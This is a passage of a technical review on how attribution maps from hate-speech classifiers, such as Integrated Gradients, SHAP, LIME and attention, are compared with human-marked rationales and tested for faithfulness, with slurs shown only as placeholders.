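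If the program computes attributions for the predicted class, which for a false negative is "harmless", the insinuation scores −1.5 and appears in the colour for evidence against the prediction, which a reader could easily miss. Rescaling the colours within each post can also mislead. If the largest score in a missed post is 0.02, rescaling turns it deep red, and the classifier appears to have responded strongly when it barely responded at all.

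Arithmetic may also explain much of the weakness Dhara and Sheth saw in their false negatives. They favoured confident predictions, and a classifier that confidently misses a toxic comment gives it a toxicity near 0. Suppose the comment gets 0.03 and the baseline 0.02. By completeness, the IG scores must add up to 0.01, so the map will be faint whatever the comment contains, unless large positive and negative scores cancel. With Liu and Avci's undecided baseline, which has a probability of 0.5, the scores would add up to −0.47, and the map would show plenty of evidence that the comment is harmless. Only the baseline differs between the two cases, so a faint map is poor evidence about how the classifier handled an implied insult.

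### Four methods compared with words that people marked

*Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations* (Jeyaraj and Delany, 2025) is mainly about gender stereotypes, but it also reports numbers for IG on hate speech. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on 1,000 posts from a white-supremacist forum, half of them hateful, and tested it on another 1,000. It flagged 420 of the 500 hateful test posts. Three crowd workers then highlighted the words that made each of these posts hateful, and the researchers kept the words that at least two workers marked.

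They compared these words with the top-scoring words from LIME, SHAP, IG and the model's attention weights. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If people mark [slur] and "thieves" while a method's top-scoring words are [slur] and "moved", the index is 1/3. They did the same for a classifier of gender stereotypes.

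| Method | Hate speech | Gender stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| IG | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Attention | 0.56 | 0.38 |

All four methods did better on hate speech. Jeyaraj and Delany suggest this is because hate speech contains strong markers, such as slurs and the word "kill", which the methods tended to highlight. This is plausible, but they could not check it because they did not separate explicit from implicit hateful posts.

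The stereotype results suggest indirectly that the difficulty with ordinary words is not peculiar to gradients. People convey gender stereotypes mostly through ordinary words, as they often do implicit hate. Only about 5% of the words that at least two workers marked were explicitly gendered, such as "mother" or "manly". If gradients had a special difficulty with ordinary words, IG's score should have fallen more than SHAP's between the two tasks, but IG's fell by 0.18 and SHAP's by 0.27. This evidence is weak because the two tasks used different texts and separately trained classifiers.

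The hate-speech figures probably overstate how well every method performs. Jeyaraj and Delany tuned each method's cut-off score to maximise its agreement with the human-marked words. They also left out the posts that the classifier had missed, which are likely to include much of the implicit hate. And they ignored the scores of stopwords, which are common words such as "and". Ignoring them makes sense for slurs but not for a post like "I like him and he's white", where "and" conveys the insult. The crowd workers also disagreed with each other, and all three marked a word in common in only 150 of the 420 posts.

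They also found that SHAP and IG selected nearly the same words on the stereotype task, with a Jaccard index of 0.95. This is hard to reconcile with Dhara and Sheth's contrast between a focused SHAP and a diffuse IG, though it doesn't contradict it, because two methods can select the same words and still distribute the score among them differently. But the contrast may not hold for other models and texts.

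Results in other comparisons also depend on the method. Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, ranked gradient methods below methods that alter the input and above attention. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026 preprint, not peer reviewed) measured how similarly the methods rank the words of a post, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. IG and gradient times input scored only 0.25 to 0.30. Both are gradient methods, so a claim about what "gradient attributions" highlight should name the method.

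### Studies that separate explicit from implicit hate

The obvious way to settle the question is to compare attributions on explicit posts with those on implicit posts. A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that does this for gradient attributions, on Latent Hatred or any similar dataset, but the search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

Gunturi, Ding and Rho (2023) came closest in *ToxVis*. They trained several classifiers on 14,473 posts to distinguish explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless text, and built a website that displays IG scores for the label a classifier chooses. They reported the classifiers' accuracy but did not compare the maps for the two kinds of hate. Such a comparison would need care because the maps explain different outputs. A score for "implicit hate" partly measures evidence against "explicit hate", so a slur could receive a negative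 score in a hateful post.

*HatePrototypes* (2025) separates explicit from implicit hate benchmarks, but it measures how many of a model's layers are needed to classify a post, not which words the model used. Implicit posts needed more layers, as one would expect if implicit hate depends more on how words combine.

The remaining evidence consists of individual examples. *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) applied IG to a RoBERTa model that labels each token as toxic or not. In "See a shrink you pathetic troll", IG highlighted "pathetic" and "troll". This fits the claim about overt insults, but the researchers were explaining the toxicity scores of tokens the model had already marked as toxic, so those tokens could be expected to matter. The 2026 preprint reports that gradient methods highlighted fragments of compound slurs in posts that mix languages. It illustrates this with two posts,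 using models trained to match their attributions to human rationales.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that involve implication, though it examines attention weights rather than gradients. One post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators marked "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes", among other words. The attention of an ordinary BERT classifier was scattered over neutral words, while a version trained to attend to human-marked words focused on the metaphor. Both versions classified the post as merely offensive, although it was labelled hate speech. The second version gave hate speech a probability of 39%, compared with 7% for the first.

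The other post tells someone to go back to where they came from and adds that the writer doesn't hate all immigrants. The ordinary classifier attended most to "you", "go" and "back", which express the insult. The retrained version attended to "hate" and "all", which come from the disclaimer. Eilertsen and colleagues present this as an improvement because annotators had marked those two words. But the ordinary classifier's attention seems to better reflect what makes the post hateful.

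### How to test the claim directly

A decisive test would use one classifier and explain its hate logit for every post. It would need posts in which the researcher knows which word carries the implication. One way to get them is to write posts in sets of four, with one post for each combination of a slur or neutral name and a hostile or harmless ending.

| Post | Slur | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|
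| "Another Ruritanian moved in next door. I'm sure my sister is thrilled." | No | No |
| "Another Ruritanian moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." | No | Yes |
| "Another [slur] moved in next door. I'm sure my sister is thrilled." | Yes | No |
| "Another [slur] moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." | Yes | Yes |

Readers who have not seen the maps should first confirm that the posts read as intended. Some may find the first post sarcastic, and it would then need a different ending.

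The researcher then replaces "bicycle" with "sister" and records how far the logit falls. The fall measures how much the classifier relied on the insinuation, without using an attribution method. Comparing it with the attribution for "bicycle" shows whether the classifier ignored the insinuation or the attribution map misrepresents what the classifier used.

| Effect of replacing "bicycle" | Score of "bicycle" | Interpretation |
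|---|---|---|
| Logit falls clearly | High | The classifier uses the insinuation and the map shows it |
| Logit falls clearly | Low | The map understates the insinuation |
| Logit barely changes | Low | The classifier ignores the insinuation and the map is faithful |
| Logit barely changes | High | The map overstates the insinuation, or other words supply the same evidence |

If gradients miss context, as claimed, many cases should fall in the second row. But a low score there would not be enough to show that gradients are at fault. In post A of the constructed model, removing the derogatory claim lowers the logit by 4, but IG and SHAP both score it only 2 because they split the credit between the claim and the name of the group. The test therefore needs to compare several methods on the same posts, including the plain gradient, gradient times input, SHAP and LIME. If every method understates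 "bicycle" by a similar amount, the likely cause is giving each word a single score. The complaint about gradients is justified if only the gradient methods understate it.

IG should use at least two baselines, but the matched harmless post must not be one of them. It differs from the hostile post only in the word "bicycle", so by completeness IG would attribute the entire change in the logit to that word and pass the test automatically.

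Constructed posts are artificial, so the researcher should repeat the comparison on real ones. Latent Hatred is a possible source, because annotators wrote out the implied statement behind each implicit post in simple phrases describing what a group is or does. Huang and colleagues count 6,358 tweets with such statements. Each statement could serve as an explicit counterpart to its tweet, although the two differ in length and wording. *ImpScore* (2024), a learned metric of how implicit a sentence is, could help confirm that the pairs differ in the intended way. The most implicit part of one dataset it scored was full of near-copies of a single sentence, with "clearly" in one and "surely" in another. A test that counted each copy separately would overstate its evidence.

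For real posts, people also have to mark the words that matter. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) presents a dataset of 10,000 Persian tweets, 31% of them hateful, and labels explicit and implicit hate separately. Three annotators marked the shortest passage that justified each hateful label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.64 for explicit passages and 0.44 for implicit ones. The implicit passages were also longer and often covered a whole clause. Even an ideal attribution method would probably match these annotations less well on implicit hate, so a lower overlap score would not by itself show that the method had failed. The main measure would still need to be the effect of replacing words.

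Finally, the test should report results for correctly flagged and missed posts separately, since pooling them would mix what the classifier never learned with what the map fails to show. It should also be repeated on a current large language model, because the IG results so far come from BERT-type classifiers, which are much older and smaller.

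## Comparing highlighted words with the words people mark

Much of the research that evaluates highlights against human judgement relies on one dataset, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2021), which contains about 20,000 English posts with human rationales. Similar datasets are still rare. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which adds word-level rationales in Hindi, Telugu and English, describes HateXplain as one of the few datasets that offer them even for English. The habits of HateXplain's annotators and the rules researchers use to combine their marks therefore affect which attribution methods appear to work.

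### How annotators marked the posts

Mathew and colleagues took 9,055 posts from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 253 of the 621 who took part in a trial. Three of these workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. After removing 919 posts on which all three disagreed, they had 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts.

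Only the hateful and offensive posts went on to a second step, in which two or three workers highlighted the words or phrases that could justify the label. Some of these workers were justifying a label that others had chosen. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post on average, while the average post in the dataset has about 23.

HateXplain has no rationales for normal posts, so a plausibility score on it covers only posts that people found abusive. If a classifier wrongly flags "My neighbour is Ruritanian", there are no marked words to compare its highlights with.

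To train classifiers on the marks, Mathew and colleagues converted them into one weight per word. They averaged the annotators' marks and then applied softmax, a formula that turns numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a post has five words. All three annotators mark [slur], one of them also marks a second word, and another marks a third. The averages are 1, 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0, and softmax turns them into 0.36, 0.19, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.13. The two unmarked words still have about a quarter of the weight, so the researchers used a setting called temperature to concentrate the weight on the words marked most often. At a temperature of 0.2, for example, the weights become 0.92, 0.03, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. This separates marked words from unmarked ones, but it also leaves almost no weight on the words that only one person marked.

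Other researchers use a majority vote. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a word if at least half of the annotators who supplied a rationale marked it. This rule is stricter for posts with three rationales, where a word needs two votes, than for posts with two, where one vote is enough.

### Does the sampling favour explicit words?

Mathew and colleagues collected the posts for HateXplain with a lexicon that merged three earlier lists, including the one Davidson and colleagues had used. ElSherief and colleagues instead removed every tweet with a listed term when they built Latent Hatred. The bicycle joke with "Ruritanian" in it would have entered HateXplain only if the lexicon contained that name. HateXplain also leaves out posts with links, pictures or videos, because annotators might not have seen what these added.

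The marked words reflect this selection. In the rationales for hateful posts, the three most common content words are two slurs and an old spelling of "Muslims", and they occur in 30% of those posts. For offensive posts, the top three are two insults and the word "white", and they occur in 47%. A method that highlighted a short list of words would often include at least one word the annotators marked.

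HateXplain's annotators marked an average of 5.5 tokens per post, which suggests that they seldom marked only the slur. A map that highlights only the slur would miss much of what they marked and should score badly on a typical post, even though HateXplain probably contains too much explicit hate.

HateXplain doesn't label hate as explicit or implicit, so the average HateXplain scores below can't show whether a method does worse on implicit posts.

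### IoU-F1, token-F1 and AUPRC

The usual measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human rationales for tasks such as classifying film reviews. Let H be the set of highlighted words and R the set of words that people marked. The intersection over union is

IoU = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard index that Jeyaraj and Delany used. DeYoung and colleagues considered requiring identical sets of words too harsh, so they count a match when the IoU is greater than 0.5. *IoU-F1* is the F1 score calculated from these matches. If every post has one set of highlighted words and one set of marked words, IoU-F1 is the share of posts that match.

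*Token-F1* gives partial credit for each word:

precision = |H ∩ R| / |H|

recall = |H ∩ R| / |R|

token-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One attribution map might highlight only [slur] in the joke "Another [slur] moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." A broader map might also highlight "bicycle", "thrilled" and "door".

| Words people marked | Map | Precision | Recall | Token-F1 | IoU | Match |
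|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [slur], "sure", "bicycle", "thrilled" | Slur only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | No |
| [slur], "sure", "bicycle", "thrilled" | Broader | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Yes |
| [slur] | Slur only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| [slur] | Broader | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | No |

The two halves of the table score the same maps against different sets of annotator marks, and the map that does better in the first half does worse in the second. The scores would be the same whether the classifier had used the joke or ignored it.

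*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't need a fixed cut-off for which words count as highlighted. A program ranks the words by score, lowers the cut-off one word at a time and records the precision and recall at each step. Suppose the four words people marked in the joke rank first ([slur]), second ("bicycle"), fourth ("thrilled") and eighth ("sure"). The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, and the average, a common way to calculate the area, is 0.81.

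That result depends only on how the words rank by score. If the slur scored 0.90 and "bicycle" 0.02, a reader would see one red word on a white background, but the AUPRC would still be 0.81. A map can therefore have a high AUPRC and still look like the ones people complain about.

The AUPRC expected by chance also varies from post to post. If people marked 5 of 23 words, a random ranking of the words scores about 0.31 on average. If they marked 4 of 12, as in the joke, it scores about 0.46. So an AUPRC of 0.5 could be clearly better than chance on one post and hardly better on another.

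DeYoung and colleagues also warn that recall is only a rough measure of whether a map is complete, because human rationales usually contain enough words to justify the label but not necessarily all the evidence. People tend to stop marking words once they have made their point. This also lowers precision, since a map loses points for highlighting real evidence that nobody marked.

### Choosing which words count as highlighted

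IoU-F1 and token-F1 need a rule that converts scores into highlighted words. *Top-k selection* highlights the k words with the highest scores. Mathew and colleagues set k to 5, about the average number of words that annotators marked. If people marked only [slur], a map that ranks it first still highlights four other words, so its IoU is 0.2. When people marked n words, the highest possible IoU is the smaller of n and 5 divided by the larger. A match requires an IoU above 0.5, which is possible only if n is between 3 and 9, so no attribution method can produce a match on a post where people marked one or two words.

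*Threshold selection* highlights every word above a fixed score, so the number of highlighted words can vary. But the result depends on how a method spreads its scores. Suppose the scores in each post add up to 1. A threshold of 0.1 highlights [slur] if its score is 0.8, but highlights nothing if the scores are spread evenly over 23 words, because each word gets about 0.04. A threshold of 0.01 would highlight all 23. If IG is more diffuse than SHAP, as Dhara and Sheth reported, the choice of threshold could decide which appears more plausible.

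In the original HateXplain experiments, no model had an IoU-F1 above 0.222, and top-k selection may be part of the reason. With attention weights as the explanation, BERT had a higher token-F1 than a recurrent network (0.497 versus 0.369) but a lower IoU-F1 (0.130 versus 0.167). These models date from 2021 or earlier, and Mathew and colleagues tested only attention and LIME.

### Four methods on English and Hinglish posts

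*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, from August 2026, adds two gradient methods, IG and gradient times input, and compares them with attention and LIME. It uses HateXplain and BullySent, a set of about 6,400 cyberbullying posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It merges hate and offensive speech into one class. The human rationale for each post contains every word that any annotator marked. IoU here is the overlap itself, with no 0.5 threshold. Each cell below gives the result for top-k selection first, then the result for threshold selection.

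| Method | HateXplain IoU | HateXplain token-F1 | BullySent IoU | BullySent token-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.45 / 0.34 |
| IG | 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.12 |
| Attention | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.17 |

Each row describes a different classifier, which the researchers trained to match the human rationales through that row's method. They give no explanation scores for the ordinary classifier. The scores therefore show how closely training can make each method's highlights match the words people mark, but they are little evidence of what the four methods would highlight on one classifier trained in the usual way.

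Even with that caveat, the table is evidence against any general ranking of the methods. On HateXplain, attention agrees best with people and LIME agrees worst. On BullySent, LIME ranks first with top-k selection, but with a threshold its overlap drops from 0.27 to 0.11, level with attention and IG. Whether the two gradient methods differ on HateXplain also depends on the selection rule. They tie at 0.21 with top-k selection, but IG leads by 0.28 to 0.19 with a threshold. An appendix to the study states that attention has the highest IoU and LIME the lowest on both datasets, which contradicts the study's own figures for BullySent.

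Some settings may have limited how well the methods performed. IG used 15 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary, and LIME used only 128 altered copies of each post. A method's agreement with people also poorly predicted how much its top words influenced the classifier. On HateXplain, removing IG's top words lowered confidence more than removing attention's did, although attention matched the annotators better.

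The study also uses Kendall's τ to measure how similarly the methods rank words. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Attention and gradient times input had the highest value, about 0.45, so they ordered roughly 72% of pairs the same way. LIME's values were near zero or negative, no better than chance.

The researchers conclude that gradient-based methods agree with each other and differ from LIME. But they count attention as gradient-based, although attention weights are not derivatives, and attention is one of the two methods that agreed most. The two real gradient methods, IG and gradient times input, agreed only moderately. The researchers say LIME differs because it scores whole words. That can't be the full explanation if they first merged the other methods' word fragments into words, as they did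 for the comparison with human rationales. LIME may also differ because the maps came from separately trained classifiers.

### Several methods on the same classifier

A fairer comparison applies several methods to one classifier. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) did this on HateXplain with IG and SHAP. IG had a higher mean AUPRC than SHAP for both BERT (0.52 against 0.43) and RoBERTa (0.56 against 0.48). Jeyaraj and Delany found SHAP ahead of IG, but they used a different measure and tuned each method's cut-off, so the reversal may not come from the methods themselves.

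Talukdar and colleagues also report the plain overlap between the two sets, which they call IOU-F1. They highlight every word that scores at or above the post's median, which is at least half of the post. In a 23-word post with five marked words, they would highlight at least 12 words, so the overlap can't exceed 5/12, or 0.42. Before taking the median, they set negative scores to 0, so if most of the words in a post score 0 or less, the median is 0 and they highlight the entire post. Their IOU-F1 of 0.26 for IG on BERT is therefore not as poor as it looks, but it isn't comparable with the IoU-F1 in other papers.

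In an Urdu dataset, the method that best matches the words people marked depends on the measure. For *Understanding hate speech*, Arshad and Shahzad (2024) collected nearly 12,000 posts by searching for hashtags, keywords and slurs, and had students mark the words that justified each label. They explained three classifiers with IG, SHAP and LIME, and calculated IoU-F1 on runs of consecutive words. For the best classifier, XLM-RoBERTa, IG had the highest IoU-F1 at 0.68, compared with 0.49 for SHAP and 0.36 for LIME. SHAP had the highest token-level F1 at 0.66, and IG had the lowest at 0.50.

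SHAP's 0.66 may be a misprint. The paper labels it a macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for marked and unmarked words. With two classes, a macro-F1 cannot be higher than accuracy, and SHAP's token accuracy was 0.55. But the measures also disagree for FinBERT, another of the classifiers. IG and SHAP tie on token-level F1 at 0.46, while IG leads on IoU-F1 by 0.64 to 0.50.

IG had the highest recall of the three methods on all three classifiers. With XLM-RoBERTa it matched 80% of the marked passages, compared with 44% for SHAP and 23% for LIME. IG's recall may be higher because it spreads its scores over more words, as Dhara and Sheth observed, or because of how Arshad and Shahzad chose the highlighted words. They attribute LIME's low recall to a restriction on the number of words it could select, which they imposed because of limited hardware.

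### How far annotators agree with each other

The words a map highlights can't match people's choices more consistently than those choices match each other. Muscato and colleagues measured how well annotators agree on HateXplain and on HateBRXplain, a similar dataset in Brazilian Portuguese. According to *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), HateBRXplain contains 7,000 comments from the Instagram accounts of Brazilian politicians in the second half of 2019, half of them offensive. Experts rather than crowd workers annotated the comments.

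Muscato and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers also calculated the average IoU between the words that different annotators marked in the same post.

| Dataset | Alpha for labels | Alpha for rationales | Average IoU between annotators |
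|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| HateBRXplain | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The paper attributes both IoU figures to HateBRXplain, but the lower one evidently belongs to HateXplain. Mathew and colleagues reported a slightly higher alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain's labels.

An alpha of 0.49 means that HateXplain's annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. They agreed more about words than about labels, probably because they marked words only in posts that a majority had already found abusive, while the label figure also includes borderline posts.

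The average IoU of 0.35 is more worrying, because it is below the 0.5 that counts as a match. If a researcher treated one annotator's marks as an attribution map and scored them against another's, the typical pair would not count as a match. The attention maps in the August 2026 comparison overlapped with the combined rationales by 0.33 to 0.38, about as much as one annotator's marks overlap with another's. This doesn't prove that the maps are as good as people, because the two figures use different references, but it does mean that a score far below 1 isn't evidence of failure.

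Annotators mark rationales more consistently in some other datasets. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators' rationales for film reviews with the majority vote and found an average F1 of 0.80. HateBRXplain's annotators also agreed with each other much more than HateXplain's did. These two datasets differ in language, platform, labels and annotator training, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

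### Hard, union and soft rationales

When annotators mark different words, researchers must decide how to combine the marks. Muscato and colleagues compared several methods. A *hard* rationale keeps the words that a majority marked. A *union* rationale keeps every word that anyone marked. A *soft* rationale gives each word a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how many annotators marked it.

One of their examples from HateXplain is a post that attacks supporters of "illegal immigration" and Muslim refugees as idiots, progressives and globalists. The three annotators' marks combine as follows.

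| Words | Annotators who marked them | Hard | Union | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "immigration", "islamic", "progressives", "globalists" | 3 | Kept | Kept | 1 |
| "illegal", "liberal" | 2 | Kept | Kept | 0.67 |
| "culture", "refugees", "idiot" | 1 | Dropped | Kept | 0.33 |

The majority vote drops "idiot", the only plain insult in the post. A map that highlighted only that word would have an IoU of 0 with the hard rationale. Majority voting can favour slurs over context, as in the joke about the bicycle, but evidently it doesn't always.

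The annotators may have marked different words because they labeled the post differently. The one who marked "idiot" had called the post offensive, while the other two had called it hate speech. An annotator explaining why a post is offensive looks for an insult, while one explaining why it is hateful looks for the group under attack. Combining their marks into one rationale mixes evidence for two different labels. The second and third annotators' marks share only 4 of 9 words, an IoU of 0.44, so they would not count as a match.

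Hard rationales discard words that only a minority of annotators marked, even when that minority understood a coded reference. Union rationales keep those words, but they also keep careless marks, and because they are longer, an attribution map that highlights only a few words has lower recall against them. Soft rationales keep the most information, but with only two or three annotators per post, their values are coarse, and a word that one person marked by mistake gets the same value as a word that only one person understood.

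Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models to match each kind of rationale and found that the softer forms generally gave better results. But with one training method on HateBRXplain, IoU-F1 fell from 0.716 with hard rationales to 0.321 with union rationales. On HateXplain, a model trained on a random selection of tokens had the highest IoU-F1, 0.557. These results are hard to interpret because Muscato and colleagues don't make clear whether they scored all the models against the same rationales. All of these scores are for attention weights, and they leave gradient methods, SHAP and LIME to future work.

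### Why IoU-F1 and AUPRC can disagree

Across the models that Muscato and colleagues tested on HateXplain, the correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01, so a model's score on one measure gave no indication of its score on the other. For example, two models used the same training method but different rationales. The one with hard rationales had an IoU-F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745, while the one with union rationales had an IoU-F1 of 0.495 and an AUPRC of 0.239.

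Some disagreement between AUPRC and IoU-F1 is expected, because AUPRC depends on the order of the words and IoU-F1 depends on which words pass a cut-off. But an AUPRC of 0.239 is no better than a random order would give on a typical post, so it is odd that the model does so well on IoU-F1. Muscato and colleagues calculate AUPRC against the soft rationale and IoU-F1 against a fixed set of words, which may explain part of the gap.

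The correlation of 0.01 is imprecise because it comes from only ten model configurations. With so few points, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. On HateBRXplain, the measured correlation was 0.35. The near-zero result is a good reason not to treat the two measures as interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that they are unrelated or show how they would behave for gradient attributions.

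The name IoU-F1 can refer to two different calculations. In the main text, Muscato and colleagues describe it with an overlap threshold such as 50%, but the formula in their appendix is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For a single post, this formula equals token-F1. For example, an IoU of 0.25 gives 0.40, the same token-F1 as for the slur-only map of the joke. Their reported IoU-F1 and token-F1 scores differ too much for both to come from this formula, so they probably used the threshold. Comparing IoU-F1 across papers therefore requires checking how each one calculated it.

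### Unequal agreement across targeted groups

An average can also hide differences between the groups that posts attack. Talukdar and colleagues define an *explanation fairness gap*. They calculate the mean agreement μ between attributions and human rationales for posts about each group g, and take the difference between the best and the worst group:

gap = max μ_g − min μ_g

For BERT with IG, the mean AUPRC was 0.58 for posts about women, 0.50 for Islam, 0.49 for Black people and 0.47 for refugees. The reported gap between groups is 0.08, although the paper's own definition gives 0.11 for these figures. For RoBERTa with IG, the gap was 0.06. With SHAP, the gaps were 0.07 for BERT and 0.05 for RoBERTa. Further training that targeted this disparity reduced the gap to 0.03 for IG and 0.02 for SHAP.

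There is only weak evidence that attribution methods explain abuse of refugees worse than abuse of women. For both BERT and RoBERTa, the differences between groups were statistically significant with IG but not with SHAP. The IG analysis used 27,566 entries, but HateXplain has only 11,415 hateful and offensive posts, so many posts must appear more than once. This repetition makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. There are also few posts about refugees, as Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge.

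AUPRC can differ between groups even when the attributions are equally good for all of them. If annotators marked a larger share of the words in posts about women, AUPRC would be higher for those posts even if the words were ranked at random. Annotators may also mark words less consistently for some groups, for instance if they recognised fewer of the coded terms. To separate these causes, researchers would need to report the chance-level AUPRC and the agreement between annotators for each group.

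Slurs alone don't seem to explain why agreement differs between target groups. With IG on BERT, maps of posts about Black people rank near the bottom for agreement with the rationales, even though an anti-Black slur is among the three words that annotators marked most often in hateful posts. This evidence is indirect, since Talukdar and colleagues did not compare posts with and without slurs.

### When no single word carries the insult

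Implicit hate poses a further problem because annotators can understand a post the same way and still mark different words. Three annotators might all see the insinuation that Ruritanians steal in the version of the joke without a slur, "Another Ruritanian moved in next door. I'm sure my bicycle is thrilled." The first might mark "bicycle", the second the whole second sentence, and the third "thrilled", because it conveys the sarcasm. The first and third would then have no marked word in common.

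A majority vote produces the hard rationale "bicycle" and "thrilled", a combination that none of the annotators chose. It has an IoU of 0.5 with the first and third annotators' marks and 0.33 with the second's. Since a match requires more than 0.5, none of the three annotators matches the rationale built from their own marks. If the post also contained a slur that everyone marked, the first and third annotators would match the combined rationale. A slur can thus make the rationales for a post look more reliable even if the annotators disagree about everything else.

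The marked words also leave out the stereotype, which the post never states. Anyone who saw only "bicycle" and "thrilled" would not know what was wrong with the post. DeYoung and colleagues expect a rationale to include enough of the text to justify the label, which for this joke would be nearly the whole post.

Muscato and colleagues saw something similar when they asked five people to rate the highlights on 40 HateXplain posts from 1 to 5. One post openly called some Muslims terrorists and used a [slur]. Four raters gave its highlights a 4 for plausibility, and one gave them a 3. Another post said that girls who join the Boy Scouts had better bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". Two raters gave its highlights a 4, and the others gave 3, 2 and 1. The researchers chose these posts to illustrate high and low agreement, so the two examples don't show how common the difference is. Some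 of the low ratings may also reflect a bad explanation, because the highlights on the second post included "real" and "women" but not "sandwiches", the word that most clearly expresses the stereotype.

Keeping each annotator's marks separate can reduce the problem. The original definition of IoU-F1 already allows this, since it counts a match with any of the human rationales. A map that highlighted "bicycle" would then match the first annotator, and one that highlighted the entire second sentence would match the second. This works less well for posts that contain both a slur and an insinuation. If one annotator marked only the slur, a map that highlights only the slur gets full credit, even if the other two annotators marked the joke.

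## Testing whether a word is necessary or sufficient for the prediction

An attribution map can perfectly match the words annotators marked even if the classifier ignored those words. To find out what the classifier used, researchers have to change the post and see whether the prediction changes. The standard tests delete words, but a method from 2022 replaces them, which avoids some of the problems with deletion.

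### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency drop

DeYoung and colleagues defined both standard measures for ERASER. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class for the post x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency drop = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "Ruritanians are thieves" a 0.90 probability of being hateful, and the map highlights "thieves". If removing "thieves" lowers the probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If keeping only "thieves" gives 0.70, the sufficiency drop is 0.20. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency drop. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means that removing the highlighted words made the classifier more confident.

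Attribution methods score every word, so the researcher must decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues' simplest rule is to delete as many words as annotators marked on average in the dataset. They also averaged the results of deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. This second approach works better for long documents than for posts, because 5% of a 20-word post is one word and 1% is less than a word.

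DeYoung and colleagues repeated the tests with random scores to see what chance would produce. On film reviews, with one BERT-based classifier, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for the plain gradient and 0.187 for LIME. Attention, the least faithful of the three methods by this measure, agreed best with human rationales (AUPRC 0.417), while LIME, the most faithful, agreed least (0.280). But DeYoung and colleagues did not consider comprehensiveness a definitive measure.

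### When a slur and its context are each enough

Deletion tests can fail when a post contains more evidence than the classifier needs. In post A of the constructed model, for example, either the slur or the claim that Ruritanians are thieves is enough for a hateful label.

| Highlighted words in post A | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency drop |
|---|---|---|
| [slur] | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "Ruritanians" and "thieves" | 0.12 | 0.12 |
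| All three | 0.88 | 0 |

A map that shows only the slur gets the same scores as a map that shows only the accusation. Deleting all three words shows that both the slur and the accusation mattered, although the low comprehensiveness of each map could suggest that neither did.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a Wikipedia comment in which annotators marked one insult but missed another. The marked words alone were enough for the classifier to call the comment a personal attack, but deleting them lowered its confidence by only 0.001 because the other insult was still there.

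In abusive text, several words may often supply the same evidence for a prediction. Carton and colleagues moved random words out of the human rationales (the words people marked as evidence) and back into the rest of the comment. On personal attacks, the remaining marked words usually still supported the prediction, and the rest of the comment soon had enough evidence to support it too. They interpret this pattern as redundancy among the marked words.

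Deletion tests also work poorly for harmless predictions. Carton and colleagues' classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an explanation that highlighted nothing in a friendly comment had a sufficiency drop of only 0.03. To correct for this, they divide comprehensiveness by the difference between the classifier's confidence in the full text and in an empty one:

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (p(x) − p(empty text))

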